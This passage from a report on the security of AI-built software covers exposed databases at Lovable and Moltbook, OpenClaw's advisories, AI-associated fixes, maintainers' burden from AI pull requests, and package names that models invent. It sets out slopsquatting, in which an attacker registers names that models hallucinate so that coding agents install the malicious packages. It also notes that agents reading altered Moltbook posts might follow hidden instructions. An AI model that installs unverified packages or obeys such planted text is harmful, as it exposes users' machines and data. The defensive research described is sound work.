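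Such data only partly covers solo developers' software. The radar includes software with public code, a published advisory and a public fix. The piano teacher's application would be included only if the teacher published the code and somebody reported the flaw. If the application just ran on a website, the teacher could fix a serious leak without leaving a public record.

### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

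A well-documented case can prove that a flaw existed, that it exposed real people's data to strangers, and sometimes that AI wrote the code. It can't show how common such flaws are, or that a person working without AI would have avoided the flaw.

CVE-2025-48757 covers weak access rules in the databases behind Lovable sites. These rules, called row-level security, determine which rows each person may read or change.

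In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, describes how the problem was discovered. On 20 March 2025, Palmer examined Linkable, a Lovable site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites, and found that outsiders could read its whole table of users, including about 500 e-mail addresses. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then ran an automated check on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (10.3%), at least one part of the database was open.

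The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to the owners' accounts with other services. The check covered only home pages, without logging in, so it probably missed some vulnerabilities. The sites came from a showcase and may differ from others built with Lovable, so the 10.3% is not an estimate for all of them.

Palmer and Low reported the problem to Lovable on 21 March. On 14 April, an engineer at the software company Palantir independently published the same flaw after using it to extract home addresses and personal debt amounts. Palmer cites this as evidence of active exploitation, though it was an engineer's public demonstration rather than a theft by criminals.

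Ten days later, Lovable released a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had any access rule but not whether the rule was right, so a rule that let everyone read every family's invoices would have passed. When Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May, outsiders could still read its data, and Palmer could add a record marked as paid without paying. Replit's staff published the CVE on 29 May.

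Lovable mainly disputed who was responsible for the data being open. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* labels the entry "disputed" because the company holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, still carried that note after an update in April 2026 and gave a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Lovable's position makes sense for a professional who knows what an access rule is, but most Lovable users describe themselves as non-technical.

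Because of this division of responsibility, better defaults could protect new sites, but each existing site needed its own rules corrected. According to Palmer, Lovable had not notified users by the end of May, so some owners may never have learned that their sites needed fixing.

There is good evidence of AI authorship for the sites as a group, since Lovable's AI generates the applications. The evidence is weaker for any single site, because its owner may have connected the database or changed its settings by hand. In the first message to Lovable, Palmer blamed a combination of users who did not understand the rules and a tool that produced insecure requests when the rules were missing. The case also shows that a CVE count is a poor measure of scale, because one CVE covers all 170 sites and any others with the same fault.

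### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, attracted a lot of attention in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that they "didn't write a single line of code" and that AI built the site from their idea of the architecture. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire main database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the flaw independently, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

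The cause was again missing row-level security in a Supabase database. Without these access rules, the key that the site sent to every visitor gave access to everything in the database.

Wiz's researchers could see 1.5 million tokens that controlled agents' accounts, about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's, so the mistake at Moltbook also put accounts on those services at risk. Outsiders could also edit any post, and the many AI agents reading the site might have followed instructions hidden in an altered post. Wiz shows what an attacker could have taken or changed, but reports no actual theft.

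Moltbook repaired the flaw quickly, with Wiz's help. The first fix, less than two hours after Wiz made contact, protected the tokens but left the private messages exposed. A second fix secured the messages about 45 minutes later, and a third stopped outsiders from changing posts. Wiz then found more exposed tables, including one with 29,631 e-mail addresses from people waiting for a new product. The last fix came at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, just over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

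Each fix solved the problem that Wiz had just described but left a similar one elsewhere. Agents in the audit by Deng and colleagues likewise added a check to some functions and not to others. A founder working alone, without Wiz's help, might well have stopped after the first fix.

Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications, and that nobody had touched Moltbook's code by hand. The founder's statement is strong evidence that AI wrote the code, though the founder was launching a social network for AI agents and so had some reason to overstate the AI's role. The statement doesn't show who caused the flaw, which Wiz traces to a single database setting. Without the original conversation, outsiders can't tell whether the agent set up the database without rules or told the founder to switch them on and the founder forgot.

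Wiz compares Moltbook's data leak to an earlier one at the AI company DeepSeek, but gives no evidence that AI-written code caused the DeepSeek leak.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw began as one person's project. It runs an AI agent on the user's own computer or server, and people can instruct the agent through chat services. By 23 September 2026, it had 629 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database, more than any other project. These advisories cover separate flaws in software that people had installed, rather than a single breach.

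Georgia Tech SSLab lists five flaws in OpenClaw from early 2026 that carry Claude Code's signature. One let outsiders past a list of approved senders because OpenClaw accepted display names, which people can change, in place of fixed account numbers. Another, involving a different chat service, let everyone in if the owner restricted access to approved senders but left the list empty. The other three could let an attacker write files outside the intended folders or make OpenClaw contact private addresses on the owner's network.

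Such mistakes can be more serious in OpenClaw than in a booking page, because someone who gets past the list of approved senders can give orders to an agent that runs commands and changes files on the owner's machine. But the advisories describe what an attacker could do, not attacks that took place.

The project fixed the flaws in new versions, releasing at least four between February and early March. Quick repairs need checking, however. Version 2026.2.22 corrected the mistake with display names, but it and the next version were affected by the mistake with empty lists. Moltbook's final fix protected every user at once because the site had only one database, whereas every OpenClaw owner has to update their own installation. Older copies stay vulnerable until their owners do so.

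AI authorship is well supported for these five flaws and probable for many of the others, but unproven for most of the 629. People may have written some of the flaws, even in a project that relies heavily on AI. The total also partly reflects attention, because a popular program that runs commands on people's computers attracts researchers, and a project that publishes every flaw looks worse than one that fixes them silently. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that originated at Google, has the second-highest total, with 421 advisories, even though a large company with security staff supports it.

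OpenClaw is therefore not a typical solo project. It probably had far more scrutiny than the piano teacher's application will ever get, and other contributors joined as it grew. But it does show how much security work one person's successful program can create. Even if each of the 629 reports took only half an hour, someone working alone would need more than 300 hours to get through them, not counting repairs.

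### Security fixes with AI signatures

The radar counts only the harm in these records, but assistants also help people repair flaws, including old ones in handwritten code. *Agents on the Patch Path* looks for AI use in these repairs. Segal and colleagues collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and looked for signs of AI in the commits that the advisories cited.

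The researchers found signs of AI use in the cited commits of 469 advisories. In 448 of these, the commit named an assistant or contained a phrase such as "AI-assisted". In the other 21, the commit only added instructions or settings for an agent, which is weak evidence that the agent wrote the fix. Two of the researchers checked all the matches by hand and discarded 29 advisories where "Devin" was a human contributor rather than the coding agent. One such contributor's name had produced matches in 32 advisories, but four of these stayed in the count because their commits mentioned AI elsewhere.

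| Year of publication | Advisories with an AI-associated fix | Share of all reviewed advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 36 | 1.0% |
| 2026, to 23 September | 431 | 4.1% |

From July to September 2026, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. The larger number of advisories does not by itself explain this growth in the share, but better signing by newer tools could explain some of it. Claude appeared in 68% of the advisories with a direct attribution, partly because it signs consistently.

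About 53% of the AI-associated fixes concerned critical or high-severity flaws, compared with 50% of other advisories from the same months. Missing authentication was more common among the AI-associated fixes (4.1% against 1.8%), and cross-site scripting was less common (3.8% against 7.6%). Some auditors found a similar pattern in new AI-built applications, so agents may partly have been fixing code that agents wrote. But Segal and colleagues point out that the projects that adopted agents early may simply be of a different kind.

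The 469 fixes and the radar's 78 flaws are not directly comparable, so they do not show that AI repairs six times as many vulnerabilities as it introduces. The fixes run to September 2026 and the flaws only to March. An agent can also repair a ten-year-old human mistake on its first day in a project, while a flaw it introduces that day may go undiscovered for years. Counting a fix also requires weaker evidence, since a signature on the cited commit is enough and no one has to establish cause. The same vulnerability can appear in both counts if an agent introduces it and later repairs it.

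A fix may also be incomplete, as Moltbook's first one was. Segal and colleagues did not test whether the fixes worked or measure how much of each the AI had written. Some of the cited commits may contain only a test or a copy of the fix for an older version of the software. The study's figures still show that developers now use AI for a visible and growing share of real security fixes.

It is unknown how many of those developers work alone. Individuals rather than organisations owned about 38% of the accounts behind the projects in the wider dataset, but a personal account can host a project with many contributors. Missing signatures are also a problem here. OpenClaw has 629 advisories, but at most 27 of them can be among the 469, because no project supplied more than 5.8% of that set. This fits Zhao's statement that most of OpenClaw's AI traces are missing, though people may also have written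 many of the repairs themselves.

The growing number of vulnerability reports has delayed warnings to users. GitHub reviews advisories before using them for Dependabot, its service that alerts developers to known flaws in their dependencies. For advisories that projects publish on GitHub, the median wait for that review rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. GitHub reviewed advisories with AI-associated fixes no faster. A solo developer who relies on these alerts may therefore learn of a flaw weeks after attackers could have read about it.

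## Package names that models invent

Code assistants sometimes name packages that don't exist. GitHub's alerts, which list known flaws in existing packages, can't cover these invented names. The mistake is usually harmless, because the install command fails and the user or the agent tries something else. But if someone has registered the invented name, the command succeeds and may run a stranger's code on the user's computer.

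### Why invented names look real

A language model writes a package name the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment. Without a search tool, it cannot look the name up. Real package names tend to follow conventions, such as joining the name of a service to a word for the task, so the model can produce a name that sounds right but belongs to no package.

Some errors probably come from the texts used to train models. In Python, the name used to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, programs load the image-processing package scikit-image with the line "import skimage". Tutorials may refer to a package by its import name or a nickname, and a model may then put that name in an install command. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, proposes this as one reason why models from different companies invent the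 same names. Another possible reason is that the models overextend the same naming conventions. Churilov did not test either explanation.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested several other explanations on 76,489 invented Python names. Only 0.17% had belonged to packages that were later removed from the PyPI registry, so outdated training data explains very little. About 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Simple misspellings were also fairly uncommon, since 13.4% of the names differed from the nearest real one by one or two characters, while 48.6% differed by six or more. The researchers concluded that the underlying causes were still unknown.

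Many invented names recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Names that reappear every time are clearly not random slips, and they are more useful to an attacker, who needs other people to receive the same suggestion. When the researchers asked four models whether a given package was real, three of them identified their own invented names with more than 75% accuracy.

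### Slopsquatting and older attacks

Slopsquatting means registering a malicious package under a name that models invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson, a developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, with coining the term and Andrew Nesbitt with popularising it. In April 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a definition that credits Larson and calls slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting".

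In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name that is one or two characters away from a popular package and waits for people to mistype. Dependency confusion exploits private packages, which a company uses internally and never publishes. If an attacker registers a private package's name on a public registry, the company's tools may fetch the public package instead. In slopsquatting, the attacker registers a name that a model invented, so the attack can work even if the user copies the name perfectly and the attacker knows none of a company's internal names.

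Spracklen and colleagues describe a simple attack. Someone publishes a malicious package under an invented name, and a model later suggests that name to another person, who installs the package without checking it. The attacker needs access to the same models as the victim, but doesn't need to alter them or break into the victim's computer. Churilov adds that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

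The attack assumes that the victim doesn't check the package, which fits vibe coding well, especially when an agent runs install commands without asking. The attack also removes the error message that normally exposes an invented name.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, 14 of which they tested in both Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would be useful for the task. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

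The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Excluding repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate of invention was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The commercial group had only three models, all from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63%.

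These rates depend heavily on how researchers collect and check the names. In an earlier test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado measured 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, whereas Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05%. Python's built-in modules don't need to be installed, so they are missing from PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that counting these modules as inventions raised the Python rates in their tests by up to 9.4 percentage points. They argue that earlier studies made this mistake, so the 2024 figures may be somewhat too high.

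### Five models in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names, and 104 of the invented names appeared in the answers of all five models. These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, which replaces all the earlier results. The previous versions reported 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names.

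The new version measures the error in two ways. The rate per mention is the share of all package names in the answers that were invented, which is the measure Spracklen and colleagues used. The rate per generation is the share of answers that contained at least one invented name. If an assistant gives ten answers with four package names each, and one of the 40 names is invented, the rate is 2.5% per mention and 10% per generation. Answers without package names lower only the rate per generation.

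| Model | Invented, per mention | Python / JavaScript, per mention | Answers with an invented name | Refusals or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% / 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% / 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% / 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% / 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% / 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

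GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst on one measure and best on the other because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Among its remaining answers, about 3.1% contained an invented name, which puts the model in the middle. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the result may not represent how people normally use it.

Most of the correction since the earlier versions concerns import names. The line "import skimage" is correct Python, but a check for a package of that name could count it as an invention. Churilov now removes a name if it appears only in import statements and a standard list matches it to a real package. A name that appears in an install command still counts, because installing it would fetch whatever is registered under that exact name. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and import names account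 for 189 of the 296 removed. The list covers only about 1,157 common import names, so the count probably still includes a few correct ones.

The earlier versions had also relied on saved package lists from 2025, which were out of date by the time the models ran. On 7 and 8 November 2026, Churilov looked up the remaining candidates in the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two independent lookups failed to find it in each of two rounds, at least 12 hours apart. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. This showed that 161 of the packages already existed when the models named them. Another 25 were registered only after a model had named them, and these stayed in the count, which came to 2,282 different invented names.

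All five models' rates fall between the best result of 2024 (3.59%) and that year's average for commercial models (5.2%). Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for lists of packages, so the comparison is too rough to show a small improvement or decline. It does suggest that the best open models have caught up with commercial ones, since DeepSeek V3.2's 4.80% is far below the 21.7% average for open models in 2024. JavaScript had the higher rate in 2024, but Python did for every model in 2026.

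The type of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Across the five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions referred to invented packages when the prompts were real Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% did when a model had written the prompts. Well-known questions may be easier because the models saw them in training. The piano teacher's requests resemble neither group because they describe a finished product rather than ask for a particular piece of code.

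The models Churilov tested are also no longer the newest, and none of them could search the web or consult a registry. The rates are for package names written from memory, and a current coding agent that looks packages up may well invent fewer.

### Names that all five models invent

In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the distinct names but 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. A malicious package under one of these names could reach users of all five models.

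Outsiders cannot register some of these names. Four belong to an npm "scope", a prefix that only its owner can use, and the owner here is the project behind the web framework Ember. In April 2026, Churilov sent the earlier list of shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. PyPI's team said its rules left 41 of the listed Python names open to registration. The list has since changed, so there is no exact figure for how many of the current 104 names outsiders could register.

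Of the 104 names, 54 differ from a real package's name by a single character, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap in practice. A malicious package under such a name could catch both people who mistype and people who copy a model's mistake. Some of these near matches are coincidence, because PyPI alone has about 857,000 names and a short invented name will often be close to one of them.

### How often the names become packages

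An invented package name causes harm only if an attacker registers it with malicious code and someone else installs the package. Churilov's registry checks provide some evidence about the first step.

Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 became packages within about six months (1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.6%). One of the 25 contained malware, according to a record published after the tests, and npm removed it. Another was an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation, and a third was also empty when Churilov examined its files. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which may include attacks, ordinary projects whose owners liked the same plausible name, and names that researchers reserved to protect people. The study has no comparison group of plausible names that no model had suggested, so it can't show how many of the 25 registrations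 had anything to do with AI.

Churilov accidentally put the full list of shared names in the project's public files on 30 April 2026, one day after the private disclosure, and it stayed there until 7 November. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Churilov wrote the analysis plan before checking the registries. The main test compared names on the list with names that exactly four of the five models had invented and that had never been public. The two groups were similar in length and in how common the names were. People registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

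Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the test was too weak to show that publishing invented names is safe. It could reliably have detected only a very large rise in the share of registered names, such as from 1% to about 10.5%. It is also unclear how many people saw the list. The archived copy had only 20 downloads, and one person had made a public copy of the project.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. npm now holds thirteen of these names with harmless placeholders, so anyone who installs one today would get a useless package but no malware. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. It is unknown whether the attackers chose these names because models suggested them. The packages may have been ordinary typosquatting, with the models repeating names from their training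 data.

The risk from any single answer appears small. On average, 2.7% of the answers in Churilov's test contained an invented name. If all invented names were equally common, about three answers in 10,000 would contain one that somebody registered within six months, and only one of those registrations is known to have been malicious. This estimate is crude because an attacker would prefer the names that models invent most often, and a single malicious package under one of them could raise the risk a great deal. The risk also adds up over a project, in which a solo developer may receive hundreds of answers.

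There is some evidence that people install packages under invented names. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison recounts how Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems that copy or scan packages also download them, so this figure is not a count of people, but Spracklen and colleagues report that other people's code came to depend on the package. Neither they nor Churilov identifies anyone harmed by a malicious package of this kind. Victims could easily go unrecorded, since someone who discovers malware may not remember that the package name came from an assistant.

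### Smaller models and agents with a registry check

Some solo developers run small models on their own computers to save money or keep their code private. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size. They asked each model to recommend packages, using 1,000 prompts for each of four programming languages. Depending on the model, between 16.1% and 47.9% of the package names were invented. In the three model families where they tested two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

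These rates are several times higher than Churilov's, but the tests differ. A model that must list packages will name more of them than one that writes code and imports only what it needs. The small models were also no longer new in 2026. Still, the gap is wide enough that a developer who switches from a leading model to a very small one should expect many more invented names.

Djire and colleagues also tried prompts that already contained a made-up package name. These prompts raised the rate of invented names by up to 45 percentage points. In Ruby, the worst language, they raised it to between 81% and 95%. A beginner who half remembers a package's name could cause the same problem by accident.

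A coding agent could avoid many of these errors by looking up each name before it installs anything. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built such an agent around an eight-billion-parameter model. It checked every name against PyPI, and if the package existed, a second program used details such as the number of maintainers to judge whether it looked suspicious. After a warning, the agent tried again and then passed the task to a larger model. Of 300 Python requests, 62% produced an answer without warnings at the first attempt and 76% by the end. Most failures were on the 105 requests written to provoke invented names. The agent almost always succeeded on routine work such as data processing.

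The larger model resolved only 14 of the 85 tasks it received. It came from the same family as the smaller one, and Raj and Sahu suggest that a second model from another company would work better. Churilov's data give some support to this, since on average two of the five models shared only about a fifth of their combined invented names. But a second model would not help with the 104 names that all five invented.

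Half of the 179 names that the agent flagged existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu interpret these as low-quality imitations of well-known projects, which is probably too pessimistic. The most frequent one, with 36 warnings, was "pil", which matches the normal import name of the image package Pillow. If the model wrote it in an import statement, the code was correct, and the warning was the same kind of mistake that Churilov had to remove from the earlier counts. The flagged names on PyPI therefore don't show that attackers already control half of the names a model invents.

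Other agents also check package registries. *Slopsquatting*, by the security company Trend Micro, examines coding agents, including a setup in which a separate server validates package names. Churilov expects that looking packages up could eliminate invented names. It would not eliminate slopsquatting, because a malicious package passes the lookup once somebody has registered it. An agent would also need to judge whether the package is trustworthy, and in Raj and Sahu's experiment this was the step that produced doubtful warnings.

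### Changing how models choose names

Companies that make or host models can also reduce invented names, which would protect users who never check them. One method, retrieval, searches a database of real packages and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. In tests by Djire and colleagues, it cut the average rate of invented names for small models from 29.7% to 18.1%. But adding real names to a prompt can also increase invented names. Retrieval lowered the rate for Python, Ruby and Rust, but raised it for JavaScript in seven of the eight models, by an average of 12.7 points over all eight. The researchers suspect a problem with their JavaScript database or its settings.

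Other methods retrain the model. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models, which means that they continued their training, using only answers without invented names. This worked well but damaged the models' general ability to write code. *LLM Ghostbusters*, by Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), presents a more selective method called adaptive unlearning:

1. The model answers a set of programming prompts, and a program checks every package name in the answers against PyPI.
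2. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. It keeps the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before, to protect its other abilities.
3. When a prompt stops producing inventions or has been through five rounds, the model rewords it, and the process starts again.

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and restricts what it can write. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors the model's output until an install command appears, then blocks every fragment that could not lead to a name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. After "sci", for example, the model can continue towards scikit-image but not towards a name that isn't on the list.

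| Method | Model tested | Invented names before | Invented names after | Coding test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 51.4% → 25.3% |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 19.6% → 16.4% |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4% → 73.2% |
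| PackMonitor | Five models of about 7B to 8B | 3.25% to 8.39% | 0% | Unchanged |

The "B" in the model names stands for billions of parameters. The starting rates differ partly because the researchers used different prompts, so the rows don't rank the methods exactly. For adaptive unlearning, the researchers chose 20 Python prompts because they led models to invent many package names. They tested the result on 40 new prompts, but these were variants of the same 20, so the method may work less well on unrelated tasks. These experiments also don't show that it works on the largest models, which would cost far more to retrain.

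PackMonitor's result of zero is more certain because the method blocks every unlisted name in the commands it monitors. It also added only 7% to 28% to the time the models needed. But Liu and colleagues tested it only on "pip install" commands in chat answers, not on dependency files or on coding agents, which many solo developers now use. The method also forces the model to choose a real package, which may be the wrong one for the task.

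Both adaptive unlearning and PackMonitor rely on the registry to determine which names are good. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, adaptive unlearning would train the model to suggest it more often, and PackMonitor would let it through. Churilov's results suggest that this would affect about one invented name in a hundred after six months, though most of those packages may be harmless. A provider could use a list from before the attacker registered the name, but the model could then no longer recommend genuine packages that appeared later. Each update to the list would add new malicious packages along with the genuine ones, unless someone had checked them first.

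## The work that AI-built code gives to maintainers

A software package needs a maintainer to keep it working, review proposed changes and answer reports of flaws. AI adds to this work in three ways. People who build a project with AI have to maintain it once others rely on it, and maintainers also receive AI-written pull requests and AI-written vulnerability reports from strangers. Someone who struggles to maintain an AI-built project at least saved time building it, but a maintainer who reviews a stranger's pull request or report is spending time on something that saved time only for the sender.

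### Looking after one's own project

An agent may save the piano teacher months of work on the booking application. But if the reminders stop going out a year later, the teacher has to get them working again or parents will miss lessons.

Most projects on GitHub probably never matter much to anyone but their owner. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that only 10.32 million of about 125 million GitHub projects (8%) have ever received a star. Stars are a poor measure of how much a booking page matters, though, because its users are families, not programmers.

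The audits and code histories lack good data on how long owners maintain AI-built projects and how they respond to bug and security reports. Many of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected had commits for only a few days, but a project without new commits may be abandoned, finished or in daily use.

Industry teams told Waseem and colleagues that a single request to fix something could rewrite large parts of an application before anyone had reviewed the previous version. They also found that the difficulty of fitting the parts together grew much faster than the number of visible features. An owner who understood the first version may therefore not understand the third. The teams were willing to use vibe coding for prototypes and internal tools, but considered it unsafe for customers without extra review.

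An owner who can't explain the code will also struggle to judge a report of a security flaw in it. If a parent writes that other families' invoices are visible, the teacher can check by logging in with a second account. A report that the login page reveals which usernames exist is much harder to check. The teacher could pass it to the agent, but couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed a real flaw, missed it or changed code that was already safe.

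Some owners protect their time by refusing outside code. FrankenTUI's developer, who maintains it as an open-source toolkit for text-based interfaces, merges no pull requests from other people. According to the documentation, the developer publishes at a very high rate across many projects and could not keep that up while reviewing outside code. The developer does welcome bug reports and uses agents to help sort them. This is practical for a prolific solo developer, but it makes other people less likely to learn the code well enough to take over.

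### Changes from strangers

A stranger can ask an agent to fix a problem in somebody else's project and submit the change within minutes. The maintainer still has to read the change, test it and decide whether to look after the new code for years. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published in February 2026, attributes the strain on maintainers to this imbalance. It adds that most contributors mean well, and that large projects such as Linux had to filter out poor contributions long before AI.

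Godot, an open-source game engine, had too few reviewers even before AI. In a statement on its rules for contributors, Godot (2026) says it managed to ignore the shortage until AI increased the number of pull requests further. Reviewing used to be tedious but rewarding, because the reviewer was teaching a newcomer who might become a maintainer. If the newcomer just passes the comments on to a model, volunteers have less reason to spend their free time reviewing.

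Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main developers, described the AI-written pull requests as "increasingly draining and demoralizing". PCGamesN's *A recent rise in "AI slop" code submissions is "draining and demoralizing"* quotes Verschelde as saying that maintainers had to second-guess every newcomer's pull request, several times a day. Newcomers who write their own code therefore also face more suspicion.

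Godot already bans people who submit vibe-coded changes or let agents contribute on their own. Its planned rules limit AI to minor help, such as completing a line, and require contributors to disclose it. They also forbid AI-written text in discussions, except for translations. Anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests will need permission before proposing a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. That last rule may be the most practical, because maintainers can enforce it without knowing who used AI.

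Other projects object to the pull requests but not to AI. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) announced in January that the drawing software tldraw would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders, although its own developers write code with AI. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, some of the worst pull requests had started with Ruiz's own tools. Ruiz had used AI scripts to turn hasty notes into descriptions of problems to fix. Contributors gave these descriptions to their own agents, which wrote code based on details that Ruiz's AI had invented. Ruiz also asked why a maintainer would want outsiders to write code if writing it is now the easy part, an objection that better models would only strengthen.

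Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, started with a milder rule in August 2025, when he required contributors to disclose any use of AI. By late January 2026, outsiders could use AI only on problems that the project had already agreed to fix, and anyone who submitted bad AI-written code risked a permanent ban. RedMonk quotes Hashimoto as saying that the policy was "not an anti-AI stance" and that many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day.

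GitHub now lets a project's owner limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off entirely. Owners can also temporarily restrict what certain users may do. In February, GitHub said that it would soon let maintainers delete pull requests, and that it was considering rules a contribution must meet before anyone can submit it. It acknowledged that restrictions can affect well-meaning newcomers most. The existing controls save reviewers time, but they keep out good changes along with bad ones. GitHub also added to the problem in May 2025 by launching a feature that uses Copilot to write bug reports. According to RedMonk, GitHub would not let maintainers block these reports.

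The maintainers' accounts show that the burden exists but not how common it is. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026) reports a similar increase across more than 300 projects, many of them obscure, but gives no figures. All of these accounts date from early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then.

A later account comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In October 2026, he saw a steep rise in pull requests made with AI. Their quality varied, and many came with long AI-written explanations. In his weekly e-mail of 24 October, he wrote that he suspected some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had produced. The project responded by limiting all contributors, whether or not they used AI, to two open pull requests at a time.

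However, curl has also gained contributors. Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 21 November 2026 reports that the project had accepted code from over 200 people that year, a record. Only 14 people had made ten or more commits, and five of those were newcomers. Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 5 December 2026 credits AI with giving many of the new contributors the help and confidence they needed. Stenberg spends more time reviewing their work but welcomes the larger team. At least some people who start with AI evidently stay, which Godot's reviewers feared would no longer happen.

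### What acceptance rates measure

Larger studies of agents' pull requests seem to give a more favourable picture. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), projects had merged, or accepted, 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five agents. They had closed 21.6% without merging them, and the rest were still open. The results varied widely between agents:

| Agent | Merged | Median time to a decision |
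|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | Under 1 hour |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

These figures don't contradict the maintainers, because they probably include both strangers' pull requests and ones that developers requested, and may have approved, for their own projects.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, shows that acceptance depends heavily on the project. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the new ones, while those that had accepted over 90% accepted 84%. In the low-acceptance group, maintainers rejected 94% of the 47 fixes from accounts without a recorded link to the project. Most of these accounts were Copilot's and Devin's own, which don't reveal who asked for the change. The high-acceptance group accepted 96% of the fixes from Codex, and 97%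 of those accepted had received no third-party review. A high acceptance rate can therefore reflect a lack of review as well as good code.

Acceptance rates also vary by type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 84.0% of pull requests for routine chores were accepted, compared with 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. It reports an overall rate of 68.0% for Copilot, while the table shows 43.0%, so these percentages depend heavily on which pull requests the researchers include.

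*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues that makes a fairer comparison, between pull requests that the same people created for the same projects with and without Claude Code. Projects merged the ones created with Claude Code less often. Other studies the paper cites found that common reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests include duplicated work, failed tests and reviewers who give up on them. Maintainers closed most of the rejected pull requests without commenting on any line of the code.

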